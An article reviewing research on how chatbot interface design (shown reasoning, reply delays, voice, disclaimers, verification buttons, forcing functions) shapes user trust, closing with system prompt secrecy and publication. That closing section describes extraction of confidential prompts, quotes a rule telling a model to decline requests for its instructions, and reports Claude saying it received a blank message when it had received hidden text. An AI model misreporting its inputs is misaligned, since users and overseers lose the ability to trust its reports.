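Long reasoning gives a reader more places to find a mistake, but some kinds of mistake are much easier to find than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one moral judgement about a scene presented in a picture and a short text. GPT-4V wrote the reasoning, and the researchers either left it intact or inserted one of three errors.

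| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| A necessary step missing | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| A contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| An invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Six in ten readers failed to notice a missing step, the error they caught least often. Park and colleagues also examined unaltered reasoning from six models and found that missing steps were the most common fault. Summarised reasoning could make the problem worse, since a reader cannot tell whether the model skipped a step or the summary omitted it. This is an inference, as the experiment did not use summaries.

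All of these rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary reading, because Park and colleagues asked whether the reasoning contained an error before they asked anything else. Few people read a chatbot's reasoning with that question in mind.

Replacing cautious or neutral wording with "definitely" and "it is evident that" affected readers' scrutiny more than their opinions. The confident tone lowered the odds that a reader would report an error by almost 40% compared with a neutral tone, but hardly changed trust or agreement. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, certainty did raise trust, perhaps because each participant saw all three versions and could compare them.

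People who agreed with the model's verdict also tended to trust it (a correlation of 0.82) and were less likely to report an error. Park and colleagues think that people read an argument less critically when they like its conclusion. But people could equally have rejected the verdict because they noticed a contradiction.

A tidier layout does not seem to fix this. Lim and colleagues had 50 people compare six ways of presenting GPT-5's work on arithmetic, factual and logical problems. The formats included the answer alone, an ordinary chain of steps, a plan that was then carried out, and a breakdown into smaller questions. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers used only the 27 of 140 candidate problems that GPT-5 had solved correctly in all six formats. They planted a single error in some of the traces.

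Participants preferred the plans and the smaller questions, but they were better at finding errors in the ordinary chain of steps. With the formats they preferred, they reported more errors that were not there, and they expressed high trust and little willingness to check. Headings and numbered parts may make reasoning look already checked. Participants in Sun and colleagues' study had asked for this kind of structure, saying that separate steps would show them where an answer went wrong. Users' requests may therefore be a bad basis for design.

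### Why replies appear word by word

Chatbot replies began appearing piece by piece as a by-product of how language models work. *Eloquent* (2024) explains that the model first processes the whole prompt at once. It then generates one token at a time, adding each to the text before generating the next, until it produces a token that marks the end. The server can send each token as soon as it is generated, which is called streaming, or send the whole reply once it is complete.

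Streaming shortens the wait before anything appears. In *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat*, Bermudez Schettino, Dasmeh and Brinkmann (2025) timed an interface they built for researchers, using GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The first characters appeared after a median of 0.55 to 2.04 seconds with streaming and 1.29 to 3.09 seconds without it. Complete replies took a median of 12.5 to 16.1 seconds, but most of that was animation, because the interface reveals one character every 20 milliseconds even if the rest has already arrived. The appearance of someone typing can therefore be partly or wholly a design choice.

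Designers can separately adjust the wait before a reply's first word and the pace at which the rest appears. *Streaming, Fast and Slow* (2025) considers adapting the pace to the reader and cites similar older systems, such as public displays that tracked people's eyes and scrolled accordingly. Experiments on trust provide more evidence about the wait than about the pace.

For decades, designers treated any wait as a drawback. The usual guidelines were that a response within a tenth of a second feels immediate, that a delay of up to one second doesn't interrupt the user's train of thought, and that attention drifts after about ten seconds. These guidelines came from systems with predictable results. Users might instead take a chatbot's pause as a sign that it is thinking, as they would with a person.

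Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, tested reply delays with 240 Americans who used GPT-4o for three small writing or advice tasks, such as inventing a slogan or answering a friend who wants to become an artist. The first word of every reply appeared after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, depending on the group, and the rest always followed at 25 tokens a second. The server created the delay by holding back the start of a reply that GPT-4o had already begun.

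Tan and colleagues found that people who waited longer for replies rated them as more thoughtful. The average rating out of 7 was 5.76 after 2 seconds, 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20 seconds. People who waited 9 seconds also rated the replies as more useful (6.44) than people who waited 2 seconds (6.19). The evidence for usefulness is weaker because the researchers tested seven such ratings, and one or two can differ by chance.

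The delay had no significant effect on trust in the information, which averaged between 5.80 and 6.19 across the groups. However long they waited, people sent about the same number of prompts, copied about the same amount of text and rarely asked for a new version. This difference between opinion and behaviour is reassuring, since the longer wait did not make the answers any better.

Of the 140 participants who noticed a delay and explained in their comments how they interpreted it, nearly half said it made little or no difference. About 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing, and 14% suspected a technical fault, mostly when the waits were longest. Only five said they had used the time to plan or reread, so a pause by itself does not seem to prompt much reflection.

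The tasks had no right or wrong answers, which limits what the experiment can show about misplaced trust. A wait might matter more when someone asks for a fact and has only the reply to go on. Tan and colleagues also had to exclude 63 people who waited much longer than intended, though enough people remained to detect the effects they were looking for.

Many real products offer a quick mode and a slower one that reasons at length for greater accuracy, so a user who has waited 20 seconds may well be getting a better answer. But a company could also add a delay without improving the answer. Tan and colleagues' result suggests that this would make the reply seem more considered, and users would be unable to tell the two kinds of wait apart.

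Less is known about the pace of the text itself. Twenty-five tokens a second is several times faster than most people read, so participants in all three groups probably ended up reading finished text. Bermudez Schettino and colleagues designed streaming to make people less frustrated and less likely to give up, but they describe this benefit as a hypothesis not yet tested with their interface.

### Conversation or dashboard

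A company that wants its staff to use its data can build a chatbot that answers questions about the data, or a dashboard of charts and filters that staff search themselves. A dashboard shows many figures at once and where a conclusion comes from. With a chatbot, staff don't have to search, but they get the findings one reply at a time.

*Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) compared a chatbot with a dashboard in a study of 20 people, 18 of them from computer science. The chatbot seemed to take less effort, while the dashboard remained useful for getting an overview and checking results. The sample was too small for firm conclusions, and the researchers treated the study as preparation for a larger one.

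For that larger experiment, reported in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) recruited managers in manufacturing and related industries and analysed the results of 134. About half used a chatbot based on GPT-4o that could look up machine signals, alarms and maintenance records. The others used a dashboard with the same data. Everyone did three tasks. The first, an easy one, was to find the day with the lowest consumption.

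| Task | Accuracy, chatbot | Accuracy, dashboard | Time, chatbot | Time, dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 93% | 86% | 81 s | 118 s |
| Medium | 87% | 83% | 209 s | 181 s |
| Hard | 47% | 50% | 380 s | 339 s |

Managers found the work less demanding with the chatbot. This advantage shrank by more than half between the easy task and the hard one but did not vanish. The chatbot was clearly faster only on the easy task, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly (75.6% with the chatbot and 73.0% with the dashboard). Everyone did the tasks in the same order, so some of the change may reflect practice. Dashboard users had more to learn at the start, so they had more to gain from practice.

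After each task, the managers rated how likely they were to act solely on the tool's output. Their ratings did not differ reliably between the chatbot and the dashboard, and neither did their willingness to act after asking a colleague for a second opinion. Lower effort evidently did not make them more willing to rely on the tool alone, as one might have feared because people readily mistake ease of reading for truth.

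On a third question, managers were more willing to rely on the chatbot than on the dashboard if they could first verify the result with another analytical tool. Perhaps they saw the chatbot as a quick way to get a provisional answer that needed checking, which would be a sound way to use it. This was the only significant result of the three, though, and the researchers treat it as exploratory.

In another exploratory result, people who rated their own data skills as low were about 12 percentage points more accurate with the chatbot, while others did about equally well with either. If this holds up, the people who gain most from a chatbot are also the least able to notice when it misreads the data.

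The experiment recorded what managers said they would do, and most would presumably hesitate to say they would act on the output of any single tool. It also scored decisions without separating cases where the chatbot was right from cases where it was wrong. A manager who failed the hard task may have accepted a bad reply, misunderstood a good one or asked the wrong question. The results therefore support the claim that chat feels easier, but they do not show whether it leads people to accept more errors.

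### Voices, faces and first-person speech

In their review of earlier work, Tan and colleagues note that people tend to apply the rules of human conversation to machines that talk. A voice strengthens the impression that someone is speaking, since it has a tone, tempo and accent. Spoken answers are also harder to inspect, because a listener cannot skim back to a doubtful figure or see a link beside it.

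The best evidence on voice comes from *Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2024), an experiment with 2,165 Americans. Participants used a mock chatbot that replied either in text or in text with speech, and called itself either "I" or "the system". Those who heard the replies as well as reading them thought the chatbot was more human-like and its information more accurate. The use of "I" also raised accuracy ratings and made the information seem less risky, but only in one of the contexts tested.

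The sample was large, so the effect of speech is unlikely to be due to chance, and speech gives a listener no evidence that a claim is true. But the experiment measured ratings, so it cannot show whether people are more likely to act on a wrong answer when they hear it.

First-person wording can also make people more cautious, as the first-person hedges tested by Kim, Liao and colleagues did. The word "I" may make the claim or doubt that follows more noticeable. If so, banning chatbots from speaking in the first person could remove a useful warning along with a misleading impression.

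The evidence that names and faces affect trust is much weaker. The label "AI nurse", for instance, made little difference, and studies of avatars are often very small. A 2025 study of avatars and fonts had only nine participants, all students. In a group that small, one person answering 7 instead of 1 moves the average by two thirds of a point, which is more than most of the effects in this field.

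What people hear about a chatbot beforehand may matter more than its face. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023) had 310 people talk to a mental health support chatbot after telling each of them that the AI had caring motives, manipulative motives or no motives. The introduction did not change how the chatbot worked. Some participants used a version based on GPT-3, and others used a simple rule-based program in the style of ELIZA.

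Of the people told that the AI was caring, 88% believed it afterwards, as did 79% of those told that it had no motives, but only 44% of those told that it was manipulative. People who thought the AI was caring also found it more trustworthy, more empathetic and better at its job. The description mattered more with GPT-3 than with the simple program, probably because a more capable model responds to the user's tone, so someone who expects kindness writes kindly and gets a kind reply that confirms the expectation.

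Part of this evidence is weaker than it looks, because the researchers randomly assigned the introductions but not participants' beliefs about the AI. Enjoying the conversation may have led people to believe the AI was caring, rather than the other way around. The low figure for the manipulative introduction is more informative, as it suggests that a pleasant conversation can override a warning within minutes. GPT-3 is long obsolete, but the finding is mainly about people, and newer models are better at matching a user's tone. Weizenbaum had noticed something similar with ELIZA.

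### Which of the four has solid evidence

Of these features, displayed reasoning has the best evidence, because several experiments varied whether the reasoning or the answer was correct. Two of these experiments, which used different tasks and models, found that readers react to visible flaws and are unduly swayed by confident wording. It is still unclear whether showing reasoning helps people reject wrong answers, because the only experiment that compared it with showing no reasoning had just 25 people per group.

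One large experiment on voice makes the rise in perceived accuracy believable but provides no evidence about decisions. In the single, reasonably sized experiment on timing, a delay improved impressions but did not change trust or behaviour. The comparison of chatbots and dashboards supports a difference in effort but gives no solid evidence of a difference in reliance. There is almost no evidence for effects of avatars or names. A designer who wants people to catch more errors has no good reason yet to choose any of these features over a specific, checkable answer with a source that supports it.

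## Warnings, disclaimers and verification tools

A company can try to make its users more careful instead of changing how an answer looks. The mildest way is a permanent notice on the screen, and the most demanding is a step users must complete before they can continue. A built-in weakness of warnings is that a company usually has to attach the same one to its chatbot's right and wrong answers, because it seldom knows which are wrong.

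### Standing notices

In January 2026, ChatGPT's standing notice read "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Consider checking important information." *AI talking science*, by Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues, tested a similar disclaimer on 508 people in Germany in October 2023. Participants read a conversation in which a fictional chatbot explained nanoparticles in sunscreen. Some also read that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and its information might be of poor quality. The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy they found the chatbot or how credible they found the information, both of which depended far more on their existing attitude to chatbots.

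Many participants may not have taken in the disclaimer, since 55% failed a question about whether they had read anything about the data sources. But excluding them did not produce a significant effect either. Greussing and colleagues suggest that the wording may have been too general. The information was also correct, so lowering trust in it would have done harm. The experiment shows that such notices are weak, but it did not test whether they protect people from errors.

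In *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search* (2026), Knor, Reiss and colleagues showed 1,417 people in Germany AI-written answers about the 2024 European elections and measured whether they wanted to check them. The answers varied in disclaimer, sources, topic and whether they were true. Disclaimers did not make people significantly more likely to choose to verify, and highly credible sources made them less likely. People mostly chose to verify answers they already doubted. A notice telling everyone to check therefore seems to add little for people who have no doubts, although they need it most.

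The best result for a standing notice comes from Bo and colleagues, whose experiment also tested the highlighting of uncertain words. Participants answered each question alone, read advice from GPT-4o and answered again. In one group, every piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify it and adapt it to the problem. The researchers counted only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer, and calculated

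appropriate reliance ratio = (share of right advice adopted) / (share of wrong advice adopted)

The ratio divides the share of right advice a person adopts by the share of wrong advice they adopt. Someone who adopts 60% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice scores 1.5, and someone who cannot tell them apart scores 1. On logic questions from the LSAT, a law school admission test, the reminder raised this ratio significantly, with people adopting more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice. Neither of the other two designs raised it significantly.

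However, the reminder did not significantly increase the number of correct final answers, and the LSAT part used only two questions. When people estimated how many beans were in a jar, the same reminder made them move less towards the advice in general, without improving the ratio. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* takes the experiment as evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour. The LSAT result is a partial exception, perhaps because people had already worked on the question and could compare their own answer with the advice, which someone who asks a chatbot first cannot do.

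A label that only identifies content as AI-made can even raise trust. In *See, trust, and interact*, Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026) showed social media posts to 60 pupils at a high school in Henan, China. A simple label identifying an account as an AI bot increased trust in the bot's replies. On news posts with AI-generated images, a simple label reduced trust and willingness to share. Half of the news was fake, but real and fake stories carried the same labels, so the labels could not help pupils tell them apart. The results are only suggestive because each of the three groups had about 20 pupils.

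The placement of a notice also matters, since people cannot respond to one they never see. The Irish Examiner's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, which covers an investigation by the Guardian, reports that in early 2026 Google's AI summaries of health topics showed a warning only after users clicked "Show more". The warning then appeared below all the additional advice, in smaller and lighter type.

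### How often chatbots give medical warnings

A warning can also be part of the reply itself, but this has become rare in answers to medical questions. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, asked models released between 2022 and 2025 500 medical questions, three times each. The share of replies with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave no disclaimers.

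GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a disclaimer in 80.7% of replies about mental health but in only 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions, where a mistake can be just as dangerous.

Sharma and colleagues also defined disclaimers narrowly, counting statements such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice" but not suggestions to see a doctor. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis (2026) counted both in 908 replies that four models gave in July 2025 to real patients describing undiagnosed symptoms. Of these, 97% advised seeing a medical professional.

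Grok 3 gave no disclaimers in the first study, but 89% of its replies in the second included explicit advice for the patient to see a professional. The questions also differed, but the studies' different definitions of a disclaimer probably explain most of the gap.

The type of request can also greatly affect how often models include disclaimers. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports disclaimers in 96.9% of GPT-4o's replies about hip X-rays of children with cerebral palsy. Sharma and colleagues had found rates of 1% to 2% for OpenAI's models on other medical images by late 2024.

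| Study | What the models received | What counted | Replies with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, 2025 models | Common medical questions | A statement that the model is not a medical professional | 0.97% |
| Reis | Patients' accounts of undiagnosed symptoms | Any advice to see a professional | 97% |
| *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* | Hip X-rays | A statement that the model cannot give medical advice or a diagnosis | 60.0% (Claude) to 96.9% (GPT-4o) |

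The decline that Sharma and colleagues report for images is doubtful. They give an average of 1.05% for 2025 models, but also report rates of 26.9%, 68.8% and 26.0% for Gemini 2.0 Flash on mammograms, chest X-rays and skin photographs. An unweighted average of the four models from that year would be about 10%.

By 2025 models had largely stopped saying they were not doctors when answering ordinary medical questions, but they still often told people with symptoms to see one. These models are now out of date, and the figures cannot be applied to the models people use in late 2026. According to The Nightly's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope*, Anthropic trains Claude to acknowledge its limits as an AI when people ask medical questions. An earlier Claude model, 3.7 Sonnet, did so in 1.8% of replies by Sharma and colleagues' definition.

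Warnings can also appear or disappear for reasons unrelated to the question. *Comparing AI Chatbots to Live Practitioners of Homeopathy* (2026) found that medical disclaimers varied between chatbots and within the same one. The variation seemed to reflect changes to the chatbots more than the nature of the complaint.

Sharma and colleagues want every medical reply to include a disclaimer adapted to how serious the case is. Adapting it seems more useful than including it every time. In Reis's study, 156 of the 160 replies to high-urgency cases explicitly advised the patient to see a professional, but so did most replies to low-urgency cases. Patients can therefore learn little from that advice alone about how serious their symptoms are. Advice to seek help urgently was much more informative, since only 15 of the 213 replies containing it concerned low-urgency cases. GPT-4o classified the replies,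 and it agreed only moderately well with doctors on some models' replies. Even when urgent advice matches the danger of the symptoms, it doesn't show how likely the rest of the answer is to be right.

### What warnings in the answer do

In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people, mostly in Germany, the UK and Switzerland, to judge 15 chatbot replies about problems such as chest pain and heartburn. Seven of the replies had a disclaimer. The disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people said they would seek a second opinion.

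Participants were fairly good at telling accurate replies from inaccurate ones, and disclaimers didn't help them much. Between 62% and 87% rated each accurate reply as accurate, compared with 11% to 36% for each inaccurate one. Still, more than a third accepted wrong advice about a headache with disturbed vision.

The evidence on disclaimers is weak. A language model wrote the replies, so their wording, tone and accuracy varied along with the disclaimer. All participants also saw the replies in the same order. A stronger wish for a second opinion after one reply may therefore reflect the symptoms or growing suspicion rather than the disclaimer.

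*Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised survey of 200 people in China aged 60 or over. They all looked at screenshots of the same two chatbot answers, one about services or travel and one about poor sleep and tiredness. Half saw only the answers. The others also saw source labels and a short panel below each answer. The panel warned that the answer might be incomplete or unsuitable for them, and recommended checking authoritative sources and consulting professionals when appropriate.

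| Outcome | Plain answer | With safety cues |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to verify (1–7) | 4.41 | 4.72 |
| Intention to rely on the answer (1–7) | 5.03 | 4.97 |
| Trustworthiness (1–7) | 5.39 | 5.20 |
| Opened extra source information | 27% | 42% |

The cues significantly raised people's intention to verify and slightly lowered their trust. After the researchers adjusted for education and other characteristics, the other two differences could have been due to chance. The adjustment was necessary because 30% of the group with cues had been to college, compared with 14% of the other group.

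People who say they would check an answer may not do so. The researchers asked participants about authoritative sources and consulting professionals, which the panel had just recommended, so some participants may only have repeated its advice. The only behaviour the researchers recorded was opening a panel of source information, which takes one tap and is far easier than finding a second source or calling a doctor. Because the labels and the warning always appeared together, the survey cannot show which of them had an effect. The labels also used placeholders such as "authoritative source A" instead of the names of real sources.

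Yu and colleagues report that the cues improved "trust calibration", but they measured this as the intention to rely minus the intention to verify, both standardised. This index falls whenever people become more cautious, whether or not caution is justified. Neither answer contained an error, so the experiment could not show whether the cues helped anyone reject an incorrect answer. Yu and colleagues did find a small loss of trust in correct answers.

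### Optional checks

A button that lets users check a claim does more than a warning because it can give them evidence. In *Chat but Verify*, the main experiment on such buttons, Liao and Sundar (2026) gave 477 people false health information and tested two levels of conversational style and four verification designs.

McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, an article for Penn State, describes the procedure. The researchers told participants that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant chose one question from a list and received a false reply, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. The reply was either highly conversational or much less so. Participants also had one of the following:

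- no way to verify the reply
- a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect
- a button that they could click to check the information
- a button that they had to click before continuing

They then rated the chatbot's credibility.

People who received the highly conversational replies found the false information more credible. Liao and Sundar explain this by the negative form of the machine heuristic. They argue that a chatty assistant seems less mechanical, so people are less likely to think of what machines do badly. Random assignment of the styles makes the comparison strong.

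Greussing and colleagues found something similar in a second experiment, with 1,059 people in February 2024. Some participants saw the sunscreen information unfold gradually as a chat with typing indicators, while others saw equivalent content all at once under headings. People found the gradual version more credible and more objective, and its source more trustworthy, whether that source was a chatbot or a human scientist. The researchers had expected the chat to seem less objective. They tested the chat format, typing indicators and gradual appearance together, so any of them could be the cause. Participants also rated the scientist as more trustworthy than the chatbot (5.64 versus 5.11 out of 7).

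In Cheng and colleagues' experiment on personal disputes, a warm style did not change trust in the model's ability. Yazan (2026) found that a warm conversational style indirectly made people agree more with a chatbot when it was wrong.

The verification tools helped less broadly. The icon alone did not reduce trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button to verify. When clicking was optional, nearly half clicked the button. People who verified were also less likely to accept the false claims.

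People who chose to click may already have been more sceptical, so their lower credibility ratings don't show that clicking made them so. Suppose 100 people see an optional button. Fifty doubt the claim and rate its credibility at 3 out of 7, and the other 50 believe it and rate it at 5. If 40 doubters and 10 believers click, the average rating will be 3.4 among those who click and 4.6 among those who don't, even if the button changes nobody's mind.

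Other results suggest this concern is realistic. Knor and colleagues found that doubt came before the decision to verify. Yazan found that whether people verified an answer depended mainly on their prior trust in chatbots and less on the properties of the answer. Some people checked regardless of context, while others trusted the chatbot by default.

A fairer comparison would include everyone who had the optional button, whether or not they clicked, because the researchers assigned the button at random. It would also be fair to compare the group that had no way to verify with the group given the compulsory button, since sceptics and believers both had to click it. McVerry reports the fall in trust for people who clicked "the verification buttons", without separating the compulsory one from the optional one. Part of the fall is probably a real effect, because learning that a claim lacks evidence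 is a good reason to doubt it.

All the replies in the experiment were false, so every loss of trust was an improvement. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the tool would raise trust in true answers by correctly confirming them, or lower it by mostly reminding people to be suspicious.

Liao and Sundar's participants also probably clicked the button more often than people would in everyday use, because they asked a single question, knew that they were testing a product, and some of them read a claim as strange as the one about ginger. By comparison, people in the experiment by Ding and colleagues inspected the citations of fewer than one answer in ten.

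People are more likely to benefit from a check that takes little effort. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if verifying the answer was easier than solving the task alone. A button that returns a verdict takes less work than the source links that Kim and colleagues tested, but the user must trust the verdict. In Yazan's study, accuracy was higher among people who consulted additional AI sources, but not among those who used ordinary web search. This is a correlation, and a second AI model may share the first one's mistakes.

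### Compulsory checks

Compulsory checks, which psychologists and designers call cognitive forcing functions, reach people who would never press a button to verify an answer. They come from medicine and aviation, where a checklist or "diagnostic time-out" interrupts a routine judgement before it becomes a decision. Much of the later work on AI draws on a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos.

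Cognitive forcing functions may withhold information for a while, or require people to commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. According to *AI Watchdog*, they reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do when people make a single decision. However, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Buçinca and colleagues found the designs that reduced over-reliance most were often those people considered frustrating, complex or cumbersome.

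Ghosh and colleagues tested compulsory questions on 214 people in the UK and the US who used AI for five writing tasks. GPT-4o had produced a plan and a draft for each task, and three of the five contained a planted error. Before reviewing the draft, one group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan. A second had to consider how the result would change if a step were different. A third did both, and a fourth had no questions.

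People who identified assumptions accepted significantly fewer flawed drafts than people who answered the what-if questions, but neither group differed significantly from people who had no questions. The paper's claim that the questions about assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance" is therefore true only in comparison with the what-if questions. Asking both kinds of question worked no better than asking about assumptions alone.

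The paper's analyses also conflict. The assumptions group was the most accurate in the raw figures but the least accurate in an analysis that adjusts for people's characteristics. That analysis also reverses the difference between tasks with and without errors, so the researchers may have mislabelled its outcome, but the result needs to be replicated.

Participants rated the what-if questions as more helpful, even though the group that saw them accepted the most flawed drafts. A question can make people feel thoughtful while drawing their attention away from the mistake. People might discover that the model misunderstood the task by asking what its plan assumes, but they may learn nothing about that plan by imagining a different one.

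Bo and colleagues tested a subtler form of compulsion, in which the model argued for an answer without stating it. In the estimation task, which used a jar of beans, people had to do the last calculation themselves. Participants rejected more wrong advice in both tasks but took significantly longer. They also ignored more good advice in the estimation task, by the most sensitive measure. Some may have decided that working out the advice was not worth the trouble.

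Compulsory steps can also fail entirely. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent, and three forcing designs did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations. The designs failed particularly among people low in "need for cognition", who get little enjoyment from hard thinking. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) identifies the same people as more likely to over-rely on AI. Compulsory steps may therefore be least effective for the users who most need them.

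### The costs of caution

Warnings lose their effect with repetition. Doctors who receive too many computer alerts stop paying attention to them, and *Who Does What?* (2026) lists this among the reasons forcing functions may sometimes worsen automation bias. Bo and colleagues expect users to tune out a fixed disclaimer in the same way, and think it may work best for new or occasional users. They suggest varying the warning or showing it only when errors are especially likely.

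A person who has seen the same notice a thousand times will probably respond to it less than any participant in these experiments did. The experiments could hardly detect this effect, because each lasted a single session. Liao and Sundar's participants saw one reply, Yu and colleagues' saw two, and Bo and colleagues' answered four questions.

The other costs depend on how often the chatbot is right. Let a be the share of right answers, d the fall in acceptance of wrong answers that a check produces, and u the rise in rejection of right ones. If L is the cost of accepting a wrong answer, B the cost of rejecting a right one and c the cost of the check itself, the check is worthwhile when

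(1 − a) × d × L > a × u × B + c

Suppose a compulsory check takes 15 seconds, lowers acceptance of wrong answers by 30 percentage points and raises rejection of right ones by 2 points. Suppose also that someone who rejects a right answer spends another minute finding it elsewhere. If the chatbot is right half the time, as in many experiments, the check saves time on average when accepting a wrong answer wastes more than about 1 minute and 44 seconds. If the chatbot is right 98% of the time, that threshold rises to about 45 minutes.

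These figures are invented, but they show why a check that looks good in the laboratory can be a nuisance in a product. A wrong film recommendation rarely does as much harm as losing 45 minutes, while a wrong dose of medicine can do far more. A deployer could therefore limit compulsory checks to subjects such as drug doses and large payments, since it is much easier to recognise the subject of a question than to recognise which answers are wrong.

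## Who can see and change the system prompt

Most companies keep their chatbots' system prompts confidential, and even companies that publish one may leave parts of it out. Users therefore often can't check whether the company asked for short answers, a warm tone or few caveats. A permanent notice that the chatbot can make mistakes doesn't give them this information.

### Which companies publish their prompts

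Anthropic and xAI were the most prominent developers publishing their system prompts when Neumann and colleagues prepared the user survey for their study of what prompts contain. Microsoft publishes templates, but these are examples for companies that build on its cloud service. One Microsoft workshop for programmers recommends telling the model to "respectfully decline" if anyone asks for its instructions, because they are "confidential and permanent".

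People try to extract confidential prompts, often by getting the model to repeat them. By July 2025, the most popular collection of prompts on GitHub had about 65,900 stars, which users add much like bookmarks.

Anthropic keeps dated versions of its prompts going back to July 2024, including four for Claude Sonnet 3.5 in just over four months. This archive shows changes that users would struggle to detect from the answers. Neumann and colleagues give the example of creative writing with sexual or violent themes. Claude's instructions first allowed some of it, but within months they ruled out all graphic content of this kind.

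The archive can also show where a feature of the answers comes from. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, found that the prompt for Fable 5.1 includes an instruction to keep disclaimers and caveats brief and spend most of the reply on the main answer. A user who hadn't read the prompt might take the lack of caveats as a sign that the model was sure of its facts. The same prompt forbids Claude to reproduce song lyrics, a rule that appeared within days of news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic. It also forbids drawing well-known characters, so Claude refuses to put Sonic the Hedgehog on a child's birthday banner. A user could easily mistake that refusal for a limit of the model.

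Some instructions concern the company itself. Willison quotes a notice about Anthropic's suspension of two models in June 2026 because of US export controls. Under it, Claude should confirm the suspension if asked and describe the controls fairly without sharing personal opinions. The instruction seems reasonable, but a reader who asks Claude about Anthropic has good reason to want to know about it.

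### What the published Claude prompts leave out

Anthropic publishes prompts for the Claude website and mobile apps, but not for Claude Code or for Cowork, its desktop app for office work. The published text is also only the core of what the model receives in the apps. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about a tool for ending conversations, its answer included detailed rules that aren't in the published prompt. According to the answer, other blocks of text follow the core prompt, depending on which features are switched on, including notes on memory and guidelines for web search and citations.

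Those blocks may matter more for trust than much of the published text, because search affects whether an answer is right and citations affect whether a reader can check it. The core prompt that Anthropic published for Fable 5 does not include the instruction Breunig discussed about how many searches to run. Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), a Russian-language page with the English text of that prompt, also names six reminders that the company may send the model during a conversation, but does not give their wording. In long conversations, Anthropic attaches one of them to the user's message to help the model keep following its instructions.

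Extracted texts are far longer. On the day Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November 2026, someone known as Pliny the Liberator posted what was supposedly its complete prompt. According to 凤凰网's *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, that text has 953,659 characters, while the published prompt has 31,881. The report divides the extracted text roughly like this:

| Part of the extracted text | Characters | Share |
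|---|---|---|
| Rules on behaviour, memory and safety | 196,000 | 21% |
| Definitions of 128 tools | 330,000 | 35% |
| Manuals for 44 skills, such as filing expenses | 428,000 | 45% |

凤凰网 says that the extracted text came from Claude Code, whose prompt Anthropic doesn't publish. If so, the 3% figure compares text from two different products and doesn't show how much of the Claude app's instructions Anthropic publishes. But the extracted text includes guides to booking a restaurant by phone and renewing a prescription, which seem odd in a programming tool, so some of it may belong to another Claude product.

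Length is also a poor measure of influence. One tool's definition is 37,794 characters long, longer than the whole published prompt, yet it probably doesn't affect most answers. At about four characters per token, the full text would be nearly 240,000 tokens, so the software may well load parts of it only when a task requires them.

An earlier extraction may be a better guide to what the apps' published prompts omit. 凤凰网's *Fable 5.1遭黑客破解，27万字提示词泄露* (2026) reports that the published prompt for Fable 5.1 had about 27,000 characters and the extracted one about 275,000. The extra text included rules on memory and search and the definitions of 46 tools, similar to what Fable 5.1 described to Willison. By those figures, Anthropic published about a tenth of the prompt, although the report doesn't make clear that both texts came from the same product.

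Extracted prompts can also contain errors, depending on how people obtain them. Software that records what Claude Code sends to Anthropic's servers can capture the exact text, but when someone gets a model to recite its instructions, the output may omit passages or include invented ones.

A model can also misreport the text it has received. In a test that 凤凰网 describes, Pliny hid the words "I like turtles" in a tag that the Claude website normally uses for a technical setting. Claude twice replied that it had received a blank message. When Pliny then asked it to guess his favourite animal, it answered "turtle". Asking a chatbot about its instructions is therefore an unreliable way to learn them.

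The passage on lists in Breunig's extracted copy of the Fable 5 prompt matches Anthropic's published version word for word. Nobody outside the company can check the unpublished parts in the same way.

### What users say they want

Neumann and colleagues surveyed 109 English-speaking participants. They explained system prompts with real examples and asked about benefits and risks, then asked whether participants wanted to see the prompts and influence them.

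| Question | Yes | Depends, or only wants to know the design | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you want to see into system prompts? | 67.9% | 21.1% (depends on the situation) | 11% |
| Do you want influence over them? | 78.9% | 8.3% (wants to know how the prompt is designed) | 12.8% |

The paper's headline figure is that 89% want some transparency, but this includes the people who said it depends. They often mentioned legal, medical or financial advice, or times when a chatbot refused an innocent request.

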